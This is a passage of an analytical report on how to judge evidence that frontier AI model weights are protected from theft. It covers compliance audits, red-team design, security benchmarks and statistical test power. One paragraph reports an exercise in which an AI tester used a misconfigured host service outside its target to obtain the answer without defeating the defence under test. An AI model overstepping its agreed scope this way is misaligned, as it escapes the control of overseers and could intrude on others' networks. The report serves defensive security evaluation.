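- Before accepting a delivery of accelerators, the organisation must test a sample. It checks that the host cannot read protected memory, that attestation produces valid proofs and that the chips reject unsigned firmware.
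- The devices that encrypt traffic between sites must contain cryptographic modules validated to at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard.
- The organisation must test whether data can leave the protected network, at a frequency that it sets for itself.

The chip tests are a good example of evidence that a control operates, because each has a definite result that would count as failure. But they cover only a sample of chips, so passing them gives little protection against an attacker who tampers with one particular chip. The tests for escaping data concern one of the draft's most important controls, a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The limit is meant to prevent theft even when nobody notices the attempt, provided the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave those systems. An engineer can measure the limit directly,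 but the draft does not yet specify how low it should be.

The evidence that buildings are secure is much weaker. The draft bases its physical requirements on the US intelligence community's rules for rooms that hold highly classified information, but replaces government accreditation with certification by the company's own chief security officer or site security manager. Thiergart and colleagues list the value of such self-certification as an open question. A lab that followed the current draft would have only an employee's statement as evidence that its building could resist the world's most capable intelligence agencies.

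## How well documented controls predict resistance to attack

A developer whose controls pass every check in the previous section still has to show that those controls make theft less likely to succeed. Comparing thefts across AI developers with different controls would test this directly, but there are only a few frontier developers, and the public record contained no confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025. The evidence therefore comes from organisations that protect other things, such as card numbers, tax records, power stations and weapons.

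*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, compares seven US compliance regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemical sites, health records and payment cards. It reaches no firm conclusion about which regimes give the best security, because too little public data exists on how secure the regulated organisations are. Most of its lessons are about getting companies to comply, which a regime could do very well without stopping many attacks.

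### Fewer insurance claims

The most encouraging figures come from Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme that certifies organisations' protection against the most common internet attacks. In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a 2024 UK government speech, the cybersecurity minister said that certified organisations were 92 per cent less likely to make an insurance claim than uncertified ones, and took this as proof that the scheme works. CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) gives an earlier figure of 80 per cent fewer claims. That figure compares certified organisations with uncertified ones that held the same insurance policy, so different cover cannot explain the gap.

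There is also some evidence from the wealth manager St James's Place, which requires its partner firms to hold Cyber Essentials Plus, a version of the scheme with a technical audit. It reported about 80 per cent fewer security incidents, according to IASME's *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024*. The UK government also published an independent study, Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024). According to the government's summary of the findings in *Cyber Essentials scheme*, the scheme protects organisations of all sizes, including larger ones that already use other standards.

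The main difficulty is that few eligible organisations are certified, and those that are may already have had careful managers and good backups before they applied. Just over 31,000 held a certificate in February 2024, out of more than 5 million that were eligible, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. This objection applies less to the St James's Place figure, because the partner firms had to be certified, but a fall in incidents at one company could have other causes.

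Selection would have to be very strong to explain the whole gap, however. A 92 per cent reduction means 8 claims from certified organisations for every 100 from a similar number of uncertified ones. If the controls did nothing, uncertified organisations would have to be more than twelve times as likely to claim for other reasons. To take an invented figure, if the certified organisations would have made 25 claims without the scheme, the controls cut their claims by 68 per cent, from 25 to 8. The scheme could therefore be preventing many claims even if the 92 per cent figure is much too high.

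Most of the people quoting these figures benefit if the scheme looks effective. CyberSmart sells certification services, IASME delivers the scheme for the government, and ministers want their own policy to look successful. A percentage also doesn't show how many claims it is based on. If certified organisations made only a handful of claims, a few more would change the percentage considerably.

The larger problem for model weights is that companies claim on insurance only for losses they have noticed and can put a price on, such as a ransom or a week without computers. A spy who quietly copies a file causes no claim. Basic controls also work partly by sending opportunistic criminals to easier victims, whereas someone who wants one particular model will keep looking for a way in. The Cyber Essentials figures are therefore decent evidence that documented controls help against RAND's OC1 and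 the less determined part of OC2, but they provide almost no evidence about criminal syndicates or states.

### Five ways for a documented control to fail

A determined attacker needs only one gap, and a control that looks sound in its documentation can leave one for several reasons. The table illustrates these reasons with the rule that two people must approve every copy of the weights.

| What goes wrong | How it could happen to the two-person rule |
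|---|---|
| The control is missing, whatever the documents say | Engineers never switched the rule on for a new storage system |
| The control exists but somebody has set it up badly | Any administrator can create a second approver's account |
| The control works, but not everywhere it needs to | A research team keeps a copy on a server that the rule does not cover |
| The control works, but the attacker does not have to defeat it | An intruder reads the weights from the memory of a machine that is running the model |
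| The audit is careless or false | The auditor signs the report without opening the approval log |

A careful auditor should find a missing or badly configured control, but care helps much less if the standard doesn't cover the research team's server or the running model.

### Weapons with lists of controls

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found many missing and badly configured controls in new weapons. Its report *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) draws on cybersecurity test reports from 2012 to 2017 and interviews with officials from nine major weapons programmes. Many of the officials, including some whose systems had never had a cybersecurity assessment, believed their systems were secure because of the controls they had applied. Officials at one agency had no test results and provided a list of controls instead.

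The Defense Department's own test teams broke into weapon systems with fairly simple tools. A two-person team gained access to one system within an hour and full control within a day. Another team downloaded 100 gigabytes of data. One team made a message appear on operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. Some systems did better, including one that kept out remote attackers but not insiders or people with physical access to the equipment.

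In one programme, a test team found that staff had corrected only one of the 20 vulnerabilities identified in an earlier assessment. The team used the same vulnerabilities to take control of the system. Officials said they had identified a solution but that, for some reason, nobody had implemented it, and they blamed the contractor. Anyone who read only the plan for fixing the system would have thought it was much more secure than it was.

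Other controls existed but did little good. One system set users' permissions by role but sent its internal messages unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password and log in with it. Several systems still used the default passwords of commercial or open-source software, which testers looked up on the internet. One intrusion alarm detected the testers, but it was always red, so the operators had stopped paying attention to it. Elsewhere, logs recorded the attack, but nobody read them.

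GAO concluded that "simply having cybersecurity controls does not mean a system is secure", and the officials it interviewed agreed that penetration tests were a better indicator than compliance documents. But the nine programmes were not a representative sample, and GAO kept the systems anonymous for security reasons, so readers cannot check whether the most confident officials were responsible for the weakest systems. The systems were also still under development, so engineers may have fixed some of the flaws before anyone used the systems.

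Some officials called the tests unrealistic because the testers had more information and access than an enemy would. The test organisations replied that an enemy might spend months or years on an attack, while most tests lasted a few days to a few weeks. The officials' objection hardly applies to a default password that anyone can find online.

### What perfect compliance leaves open

For *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020), six researchers read three US standards line by line, looking for anything that could leave security worse than it should be even if an organisation followed every instruction perfectly. They assumed that the organisation did nothing else.

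| Standard | Controls | Problems found | High or extremely high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRS Publication 1075, for federal tax information | 309 | 81 | 15 |
| PCI DSS, for payment cards | 851 | 46 | 8 |
| NERC CIP 007-6, for the electricity grid | 79 | 21 | 5 |

The researchers then chose 49 of the 148 problems, mostly the more serious ones, and asked four compliance experts to assess them. The experts confirmed 36 from their own experience, judged 10 plausible and rejected three. They confirmed 35 of the 40 problems in the tax and card standards but only one of the nine in the electricity standard, where they judged another seven plausible. The electricity expert, who had helped to write the grid standards, pointed out that other documents in the same series covered some of the gaps, so a reviewer who reads one standard in isolation may be too pessimistic.

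Several of the problems were gaps in what the standards covered. The card standard applied only to the part of the network that held card data, so a company could pass with no security on the neighbouring machines from which an intruder might get in. The people who wrote the standard told the researchers that the next version would cover the whole network. The tax standard stopped protecting data if an agency replaced the IRS's copy with identical information from another source. A similar rule for model weights would protect the official file but not an identical copy that a researcher had saved under another name.

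The tax standard also required an inventory of devices but didn't require anyone to compare it with the devices that were supposed to be there, so an intruder's machine could be listed as legitimate. A register of the places where weights are stored can be wrong in the same way, even if it is neat and up to date.

Other controls were in the right place but did not address the attack. The electricity standard required companies to keep 90 days of logs, but skilled intruders can remain in a network for years, so a company could comply fully and have no record of how the intruder got in. The tax standard required users to change their passwords regularly, which can encourage them to keep written copies near their desks, so an agency might have been safer without that control.

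None of the 21 problematic passages in the electricity standard specified who had to do the work, and Stevens and colleagues blame the passive voice for much of this kind of confusion. When the grid's regulator fined Duke Energy $10 million for 127 security violations, it identified confusion about who was responsible for which tasks as a key problem.

Standards can also give companies a reason to do less. Under two parts of the card standard, assessors did extra checks only if the company had installed a particular kind of monitoring, so a company could avoid the risk of failing those checks by not installing it. In the electricity sector, a company that looked for extra weaknesses and reported one could be fined for it. If an AI developer faces similar rules, its clean record might partly reflect a decision not to look for problems.

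All four experts had seen auditors use compliance programmes as checklists, which NIST insists they are not. A card-industry assessor said that companies often put off repairs and then assigned one or two people full time for 30 to 40 days before an inspection. An audit that covers a single date would not reveal the delay.

The study counted weaknesses in documents, not break-ins. Some of the 148 problems would be very hard to exploit, and a good security team would deal with others without being told to. New York City's cyber command, whose officials assessed the tax standard, solved the inventory problem with an automatic alert for any new device on its network. But its security then depended on an alert that would not appear on a certificate of compliance.

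### Certificates for a faulty shop

Large retailers that accept cards need an on-site audit, but most online shops rely on questionnaires and remote scans by commercial companies. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020) tested these scans on an online shop built with 35 deliberate flaws. A remote scan could in principle find 29 of them, and the industry's rules required a shop to fix 26 of those before it could be certified. The researchers ordered scans from six companies, four of which were on the industry's approved list. They fixed only what each company insisted on and then asked for another scan.

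All six scanners certified the shop while it still had serious flaws. The best scanner found 21 of the 29 flaws, but those it missed included one that let customers' login details travel over the internet unencrypted. The worst found seven, and the shop received its certificate with 25 flaws remaining. None of the scanners found either of the planted SQL injection flaws, a well-known weakness that lets an attacker send commands to a database through a web form.

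All six scanners also detected that the shop's database was open to the internet, which should have meant automatic failure, but four of the companies still issued a certificate. Better software would not fix this, because the scanners had already found the problem. The shop chooses and pays the scanning company, which may partly explain the result, although the experiment did not test that.

Rahaman and colleagues then examined 1,203 real shopping and payment sites with a less intrusive scanner of their own, and found that 86 per cent had at least one flaw that should have prevented certification. They assumed that most of the sites were certified, because banks require it, but did not confirm this. The most common of these flaws, on 760 sites, was a failure to check that scripts loaded from elsewhere were the right ones, which an attacker would need some effort to exploit. Only 59 sites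 had left a database port open to the internet. The 86 per cent figure is good evidence that sites routinely broke the rules, but not that a thief could have stolen from that many of them.

The experiment also covered only automated scans, the most expensive of which cost $2,995 a year, so it is not a reason to dismiss a government team that spends weeks on site. More thorough audits can still fall short. According to Mitch and colleagues, a government inspector found in 2024 that audits of American health organisations were too narrow to assess the protection of electronic records properly. The experiment's method would transfer well to AI, however. A developer could leave a realistic dummy weights file on an unregistered server and see whether its auditor found it.

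Without an experiment of this kind, it can be hard to judge an audit from a later failure. Auditors certified the retailer Target in September 2013, and in November it suffered a breach that exposed 40 million payment cards. Rahaman and colleagues blame insecure practices inside Target's network. The dates alone don't show whether the auditors missed those practices, Target became careless after they left, or the standard didn't cover the relevant machines.

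### Whether a control is necessary

These failures count against the idea that a set of controls is enough to make a system secure. A standard usually also implies that an organisation without the controls is insecure. Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that no observation could refute this second idea.

Observation cannot disprove the claim that a control, such as two-person approval, is necessary for keeping weights secure. Disproving it would require finding a system that lacks the control and will never lose its weights. Nobody can observe that a system will never lose its weights, because one that has gone ten years without a theft may suffer one tomorrow. Similarly, Herley had used a six-character, lower-case password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without trouble, but this does not refute the advice to choose a longer one. The claim that a control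 is sufficient can be disproved, because a single theft from a system with the control refutes it.

As a result, lists of security measures tend to grow, because a new attack can justify adding a measure but a period without attacks, however long, can't justify removing one. Ranking the measures by importance is also hard. Herley cites a survey in which 231 security experts disagreed widely about which security advice matters most for ordinary users. RAND's benchmarks are open to the same criticism, because an estimated minimum is a claim about what is necessary. RAND's experts disagreed over how few people should have access to the weights, and no record of developers that had avoided theft could settle that dispute.

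The more modest claim that a control improves security can have the same problem. If organisations with and without the control fare equally well, its supporters can say that the right attack has not happened yet. Herley compares this to lifeboats, which make no difference to passengers unless the ship sinks. Supporters can avoid the problem by stating the conditions under which the control should make a visible difference, or by predicting a measurable improvement. Despite their faults, the Cyber Essentials figures are at least the right kind of evidence, because the insurance data could have shown no difference.

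A time limit, such as the one in the earlier claim about 2027, also helps. But Herley assumes that people recognise a bad outcome when it occurs. A developer may not notice a theft for years, so a false claim that the controls are sufficient could go unrefuted for that long.

Looking for missing controls is still useful, because an inspection can find a weakness before an attacker exploits it. Suppose a developer argues that an intruder who takes over an employee's laptop will still be unable to read the weights, because every stored copy is encrypted. If an assessor finds an unencrypted copy, that argument fails. The assessor only needs to show that this developer was relying on encryption, not that every secure system needs it. A red team that never got beyond the laptop would not have found the unencrypted copy.

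A missing control matters less when the developer's argument does not rely on it. New York's officials rejected two of the problems Stevens and colleagues presented to them because the city already went beyond the standard by encrypting whole tax records and gathering background checks from everywhere an employee had lived or worked. A reviewer who finds a gap in an AI developer's controls should ask what else would stop an attacker from exploiting it, and then ask for evidence that this other safeguard works.

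## Setting up an adversarial test that bears on the claim

Evidence that a safeguard works often comes from people who tried and failed to defeat it. Companies use "security testing" to mean anything from an hour of automated scanning to months of covert attack by specialists, so a reader needs to know what the testers were trying to find out before concluding anything from their failure.

### Kinds of test

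| Test | What happens | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | Software checks machines against a list of known flaws | Which known flaws are visible here? |
| Penetration test | Skilled people look for exploitable weaknesses in an agreed system | What could someone exploit in this system? |
| Bug bounty | A company pays outsiders for flaws they report | What will strangers find for this reward? |
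| Red-team exercise | Testers imitate an attacker and pursue a goal by any permitted route | Could this attacker reach the goal, and would anyone notice? |
| Threat-led test | A red team works from intelligence about who is likely to attack this organisation, and how | Could the likeliest serious attackers succeed? |
| Assumed-access test | Testers begin with something an attacker would want, such as a working account | What could an attacker do after getting in? |

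The categories overlap, since a threat-led test may also start from assumed access. The difference between a penetration test and a red-team exercise matters most for a claim about theft "by any route". A penetration test of the storage system might find no way past its login, but a red team could telephone the helpdesk and ask for a new password. A bug bounty is hard to interpret when nobody reports anything, because the company can't tell whether the system is sound or no skilled researcher has looked.

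Banks have the most developed threat-led tests. British regulators have used CBEST since 2014, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) describes a similar method for the European Union. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) now requires many large financial firms to undergo such tests. They must do so at least every three years, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide* (2025). TIBER-EU explains how to carry out the tests, but only DORA and its technical standards are binding.

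Those standards are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025). A test under them goes roughly like this:

1. A small "control team" inside the bank manages the test and hides it from the staff who defend the network. The regulator approves the scope.
2. An outside intelligence firm studies who might attack the bank and what they could learn about it. The bank chooses at least three scenarios, of which no more than one may be speculative.
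3. The testers attack live systems for at least 12 weeks, trying to reach "flags", which are objectives set in advance.
4. The bank tells the defenders about the test. Testers and defenders each write a report, then replay the attack together.

The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* similarly allows around 14 weeks for the testing phase of a project that usually lasts nine to 12 months.

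The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) reports that testers used 469 successful tactics in 13 CBEST assessments. Many of the weaknesses were basic, such as unpatched systems, passwords in spreadsheets and helpdesks that barely checked who was calling. The scenarios most often imitated capable states, organised criminals and malicious insiders, but testers could often use methods that a much weaker attacker would know. The Bank does not report how many tactics failed or how many flags testers reached, so readers cannot calculate a success rate from the 469.

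### Choices that decide what a failed attack can show

The earlier claim was that ten experienced criminals with $1 million and six months, starting from outside the company, would have at most a 5 per cent chance of stealing the weights of model M. If the developer hires a red team and wants to cite the team's failure as evidence for this claim, the value of that evidence depends largely on decisions the developer made before the test began.

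The testers should be at least as capable as the attacker in the claim. DORA's standards ask for a manager with five years' experience and two testers with two years each, who between them have taken part in at least five earlier tests. That is a reasonable minimum for a bank, but if such a team failed, it would be weak evidence that ten experienced professionals would fail too. A failure is also evidence only about the scenarios the testers tried. Intelligence firms can study a long record of attacks on banks, but there is no comparable record for AI weights, so a developer has to build its scenarios partly from RAND's list of attack vectors and partly from imagination.

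Starting access involves a trade-off. Testers who start outside the company cover the whole route to the weights, but they may spend all their time on the outer defences and never reach the inner ones. The banking schemes deal with this through "leg-ups": when testers get stuck, the control team can give them information or access so that they can attempt the next stage. A leg-up makes the test more informative as long as the report mentions it. If the testers broke into the network unaided, needed a leg-up to reach the storage system and then failed to read the weights, the reader has learned something different about each stage. Testers who start with an employee's account and still fail are good evidence about outsiders as well, since an outsider would first have to get that far. (They are also evidence about insiders, though of a more limited kind.)

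Giving testers the design documents and source code saves them weeks of working out how the system fits together, which a patient criminal could do anyway. If they still fail, the developer can't blame their ignorance of the system. If they succeed, the developer may object that a real attacker would have known less, but it should then have to explain why an attacker couldn't learn the same things in six months.

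Most tests fall furthest short on time and budget. Ten criminals working for six months put in 60 person-months, while three testers working full time for DORA's 12-week minimum put in a little over eight. An OC4 operation, with 100 people for a year, would put in 1,200, and no developer is likely to buy a test of that size. Leg-ups and source code can make up part of the difference by giving testers what an attacker would have obtained with time or money. But nobody knows how many months of work a copy of the source code replaces, so the developer should state the test's budget and openly justify how much work it assumes this help replaces.

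A test provides no evidence about the routes it excludes. The Bank of England excludes some physical attacks and floods of traffic that knock a service offline from CBEST tests. Excluding the floods hardly matters for theft, but excluding physical attacks matters a great deal if someone could walk out with a disk. Testers also have to obey the law, so they can't threaten an engineer's family or bribe a cloud company's staff. A developer should list each excluded route next to the other evidence it has about that route, because a claim about theft "by any route" still covers it.

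Whoever sets up the test must also decide whether to warn the defenders. The European Commission requires secrecy because staff who know about a test are likely to be more alert than usual. If the developer's argument depends on people noticing an intrusion, a failed attack on forewarned staff is weak evidence for it. Secrecy matters much less when the defence is encryption or a hardware limit on outgoing data, which works equally well whether or not anyone is alert. If the defenders catch the testers early in a covert test and remove them, the later defences remain untested. The Commission's rules allow testers in exceptional cases to resume after being caught, which it calls "catch-and-release". The test report should then credit the defenders with the detection and treat everything afterwards as a separate test.

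Testers and developer should agree in writing what counts as success before the attack starts. Otherwise the developer can respond to a serious intrusion by pointing out that nobody took the complete file. For model M, the main success criterion could be moving a dummy file out of the company without anyone stopping the transfer. The dummy should be the size of the smallest compressed copy that the claim would count as "usable". Other criteria might be reaching the storage system and reading a planted secret from the memory of a machine that runs the model. It also helps to record why each attempt ended, because an attempt that ran out of time is much weaker evidence for the developer's claim than one that a defence stopped.

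The last choice is who may edit the report. The company being tested usually pays the testers, and both want the company to be happy with the result. In CBEST, the firm removes personal data and technical details such as system names before the regulator sees the report, but it may not redact more than it needs to. Testers must tell the regulator if they suspect that the firm has left vulnerable systems out of scope, tipped off its defenders or altered the findings. A developer could adopt the same rules by sending an outside reviewer the testers' version of the report, with the flags, exclusions and leg-ups left in.

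A certificate can't replace that report. After a test under DORA, the regulator issues an attestation that gives the test's dates, its scope and the length of the attack phase. The attestation doesn't have to include how many flags the testers reached, so a bank could receive one even if they reached every flag. It mainly shows that the test took place according to the rules.

### What RAND asks for at each level

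At SL1, RAND asks only for a yearly internal review. Adversarial requirements begin at SL2, and each higher level includes those of the levels below it.

| Level | What the benchmark adds |
|---|---|
| SL2 | An accredited outside organisation reviews and penetration-tests the system before the developer considers it secure; a bug bounty |
| SL3 | Continuous penetration testing, plus tests of the buildings; an elite outside red team with substantial funding, the design and code, employee credentials, and any further access that would let it test another part of the system |
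| SL4 | A red team with a proven record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services; continuing research into attacks on the weight interfaces; automated and manual attempts to get data out from inside |
| SL5 | A dedicated team of top specialists that searches for vulnerabilities nobody has yet reported |

At SL3, the red team has to pay special attention to the weight interface and to the system that verifies the identity of the staff who use it. The interface is the software that lets authorised staff use the weights without being able to copy them freely. This attention is sensible because an interface that looks harmless may still expose the weights. RAND gives the example of a function that returns a single weight at a time, which someone could call repeatedly until they had the whole model.

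The exfiltration tests at SL4 start inside the protected environment. In the automated test, the developer places a program there that continually tries to copy itself out and contact a computer on the internet. In the manual test, people start on the server that holds the weights and look for unexpected ways out. The program is good at catching recent mistakes, such as a connection that someone opened and forgot to close, but it tries only the routes its programmers thought of. People can be more inventive, but they test for a limited time.

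RAND gives no team size, duration or pass mark for any of these tests, and it doesn't ask anyone at SL5 to imitate an OC5 operation. A developer that meets the SL5 testing requirements will therefore have good evidence that it looks hard for its own weaknesses, but it won't have seen its defences survive an OC5 operation, the kind of attack that defines SL5.

RAND's most demanding rule requires independent security layers, meaning the security team must believe that each layer would still protect the weights if all the others failed completely. The benchmarks call for two such layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Reviewers and red teams test each layer separately, and if any one fails, RAND considers the whole system to have failed.

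Suppose a developer relies on an interface that prevents staff from reading the weights and on a hardware limit that makes copying them out take years. A red team that attacks the system as a whole may fail at the interface and never test the limit. If someone has misconfigured the limit, the developer has only one working layer of defense and doesn't know it. Under RAND's rule, the developer lets a second group of testers past the interface and asks them to try to defeat only the hardware limit. The limit needs its own test because a capable attacker may have a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, that defeats the interface.

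The rule makes failure common. If each of eight layers had an independent 10 per cent chance of failing its test, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57 per cent. A failure means that the developer has fewer working layers than its argument assumes and should repair the failed one before relying on it again. It doesn't mean that a thief could have reached the weights.

Testing layers separately can also miss a weakness they share, even if each layer is strong alone. If one administrator can change both the interface and the hardware limit, stealing that administrator's account defeats both. The testers should therefore also look for people, accounts, suppliers and chips that two or more layers have in common.

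### Scoring the difficulty of an attack

Red-team reports often call an attack "sophisticated" without explaining what it would take to repeat it. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, has a more exact method. Evaluators score the "attack potential" by adding points for the time, expertise, access, equipment and knowledge of the product the attack needs.

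Suppose evaluators find a way to extract a key from an encryption device. With the tables in version 3.1 of the standard's evaluation manual, the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2017), the score might be:

| Factor | What the attack needs | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Three weeks, in the band "up to one month" | 4 |
| Expertise | One expert | 6 |
| Knowledge | Design information that the maker shares only under a confidentiality agreement | 3 |
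| Access | "Moderate": less than a month with the device | 4 |
| Equipment | Specialised, but obtainable without great effort | 4 |
| **Total** | | **21** |

A score of 20 to 24 means the attack needs "High" potential. If no easier attack works, the device resists attackers of "Moderate" potential, the grade below. If the design information then leaks onto the internet, those three points disappear and the score drops to 18, so "Moderate" attackers can now succeed even though the device hasn't changed.

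The scale ends at a lower level of attack than a developer of frontier models would like. Up to six months of work adds 17 points and a team of experts in several fields adds eight. The total of 25 is already "Beyond High", and evaluators don't have to fail a product over such an attack, even at the top grade. The criminals in the claim about model M have six months and ten professionals, so a top-grade certificate for the encryption device would not rule out a successful attack if they spent all their time on it.

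The points also involve a good deal of committee judgement, and they measure how difficult a known attack is, not the chance that an unknown one exists. A red team could still usefully report the same five factors for every flag it reached, so that readers could see whether the criminals in the claim could carry out the attack or only a state could.

### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run a program of this kind for decades. In its "force-on-force" exercises, a mock attacking force tries to get into a nuclear power plant and simulate the destruction of equipment, while the plant's guards try to stop it. Both sides use laser equipment instead of live ammunition.

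The attackers play a defined enemy, the "design basis threat". Federal regulations outline it as well-trained attackers who are willing to kill and to die, may attack in several teams and may have help from an insider. Details such as their number are secret. Success is defined by a "target set", a combination of equipment whose loss would probably lead to serious damage to the reactor core or spent fuel. The attackers don't win just by climbing the fence, and the plant can't claim a win if they destroyed everything in the set except one pump.

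A 2005 law requires an exercise at each plant at least once every three years and an annual report to Congress. The public version of the report gives overall results but withholds details of weaknesses at particular plants. This lets outsiders judge the industry without helping an attacker choose a target, but people who live near a plant learn little about it.

Critics have focused on independence and realism. In 2004 the industry's trade association hired the security company Wackenhut, which also guarded about half of the country's nuclear plants, to supply the mock attackers. Wackenhut could therefore be testing its own guards, and it had a commercial interest in their doing well. The 2005 law required the NRC to mitigate conflicts of interest in the exercises. GAO found in 2006 that the NRC's process for revising the design basis threat created the appearance that the revisions were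 influenced by what the industry thought it could reasonably defend against. If so, a plant could pass a fairly run exercise against mock attackers who were too weak.

Plant staff also know roughly when an exercise is coming, partly because a second set of guards has to protect the real site while the first takes part. This advance notice is tolerable in a test of whether guards can win a gunfight, but it would be a much worse flaw in a test of whether anyone notices a quiet theft of data.

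No regulator imposes an equivalent of the design basis threat on AI developers. Developers could use RAND's OC3 or OC4 as one, but at present each developer chooses which attacker to test against, and often the testers and scope too.

### Tests run by AI

AI has made it much cheaper to search software for flaws, which is one part of adversarial testing. In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws, and the average cost was about $152 per task. By late 2026, AI agents could also work through long technical tasks with little supervision, so a developer can search all the code around its weights after every change instead of paying for two weeks of experts' time once a year.

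The gain in coverage is uneven because an agent can read every line of the weight interface but can't see whether a guard checks badges or whether an engineer would accept a bribe. Attackers can use the same tools, so $10,000 probably buys a more capable attack now than it did in 2024, when RAND set the budgets for its classes. A red team that isn't allowed to use current AI therefore simulates an out-of-date attacker, and its failure will make the defences look stronger than they are.

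An AI tester can be hard to keep within the agreed scope. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) describes a hacking exercise in which the target machine had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured management service on the computer hosting the exercise and used it to start a new copy of the target. This let it obtain the answer without defeating the defence that the exercise was meant to test. In a test on live systems, an agent looking for a similar workaround could enter a customer's or supplier's network.

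A human tester who finds an unexpected machine can call the client to ask whose it is, but an AI agent may carry on, possibly on hundreds of machines at once. The European Commission already lists "scope and date kill switches" among the measures it expects of testers at banks, and they make even more sense for AI agents. The developer should block the agent's network access to everything outside the agreed targets, since the agent may not follow a written instruction to stay within them. Someone should also read the log for each captured flag to check that the agent reached it through the defence under test.

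## What a failed attack shows, and how much

A successful red-team attack seriously undermines the claim that model M's weights are secure, at least for the system as it stood during the test. After fixing the weakness, the developer needs a new test of the repaired system. A failed attack supports the claim, but perhaps not by much, depending on the test's power, meaning the probability that the test finds an exploitable weakness if one exists. If the team would have missed a weakness anyway, its failure to find one is almost no evidence that the weights are secure.

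### Updating on a failure

Suppose a reviewer thinks, before the test, that there is a 50 per cent chance the system has a route the criminals could exploit. Suppose also that the red team would find such a route 60 per cent of the time. Out of 100 such systems, 50 have a route, and the team finds it in 30 of them and misses it in 20. The team also finds nothing in the 50 systems that have no route. So it finds nothing in 70 systems, and 20 of those, or about 29 per cent, have a route.

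In general, if *p* is the chance of a route before the test and *w* is the power of the test, the chance after a failed attack is:

*p*(1 − *w*) / (1 − *pw*)

This assumes that the testers never report a route that doesn't exist, which is reasonable if they have to extract a dummy file to prove that the route works.

| Chance of a route before the test | After a failure, power 10% | After a failure, power 60% | After a failure, power 90% |
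|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 4% | 1% |
| 50% | 47% | 29% | 9% |
| 90% | 89% | 78% | 47% |

A team may have a 60 per cent chance of finding a route open to criminals, if one exists, but only a 10 per cent chance of finding one open to a leading state. If the chance that each kind of route exists was put at 50 per cent before the test, a failed attack would lower it to 29 per cent for criminals and 47 per cent for the state. A developer that cites the test as equally good evidence of security against both greatly overstates what it shows about the state.

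The starting figure is a matter of judgement, and two honest reviewers could begin at 10 and 90 per cent. Without agreeing on where to start, each can use the test to update their own figure if the developer states the test's power and explains where that number came from.

The chance of theft is lower than 29 per cent, because the criminals might miss the route too. If they are as good as the testers, their chance of finding a route is 60 per cent of 29 per cent, or about 17 per cent. That is still more than three times the 5 per cent in the claim about model M. Three failed tests of the same power would reduce the criminals' chance to about 4 per cent if the tests were independent, but they rarely are.

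### Measuring test power

The 60 per cent figure is invented, and in practice a power figure is often a guess. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) collected some real data for *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. They paid ten professionals to spend about ten hours each attacking a university's computer science network of around 8,000 machines. Together, the professionals found 49 distinct flaws. Each found between three and 13, with an average of about seven, or 14 per cent of the total.

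Whether 14 per cent is the right figure depends on how many flaws the system has. All ten testers found at least one critical flaw that gave them system or administrator access, so any one tester could have shown that the university's network was insecure. But a frontier developer hopes to have fixed nearly every flaw. If only one remains, the relevant figure is the chance of finding that particular flaw. A failed test with 14 per cent power lowers the probability that such a flaw exists only from 50 per cent to 46 per cent.

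Most commercial tests last a week or two, so their power should be higher than this. But the university's IT staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked. The 14 per cent is also a share of only the flaws that somebody found, and nobody knows how many all ten missed.

A developer could measure the power of its own tests by planting weaknesses that lead only to dummy files, without telling the testers. If the testers find six out of ten, the best estimate of their power is 60 per cent, but with so few weaknesses the 95 per cent interval runs from about 31 to 83 per cent. If they then find no real route to the weights, a prior 50 per cent chance that one exists would fall to between 15 and 41 per cent. The true figure is probably towards the upper end of that range, because the developer can plant only the kinds of weakness it has already thought of.

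### Repeated failures

The formula for a clean audit sample also works for failed attacks. If ten independent attacks all fail, the 95 per cent upper limit on the chance that the next one succeeds is about 26 per cent. Getting that limit below 5 per cent would take 59 failures in a row, and the developer won't pay for that many attacks when each one takes six months.

Ten failed attacks are weaker evidence of security if the attempts resemble each other. A team that missed a route in March because none of its members understands chip firmware will probably miss it again in June. The effect is large when the testers are AI models, which are cheap enough to run many times on the same problem. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) gave ten small, inexpensive models the source code of eight real software projects, which contained 95 flaws that the researchers' company, AISLE,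 had already found with its AI system.

The best model found roughly half of the flaws in a single pass. If each pass had an independent 50 per cent chance of finding each flaw, four passes would have found about 89 of the 95. They found 65, because some flaws were easy and turned up repeatedly, while others were hard for every model. In one version of the experiment, ten models made four passes each, and all 40 passes missed the same 11 flaws, which AISLE's system had already found. Treating those passes as independent attempts would give an upper limit of about 7 per cent on the chance that the next attempt would find one of the 11.

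Using different testers helps, but less than one might hope. One pass from each of the four best models found an average of 68 flaws, compared with 65 for four passes by the best model alone. Human teams from different backgrounds may differ more than language models do, and the university's testers did find different things. A developer that can afford four tests should still hire four different teams, but it shouldn't multiply their failure rates together as if the failures were independent.

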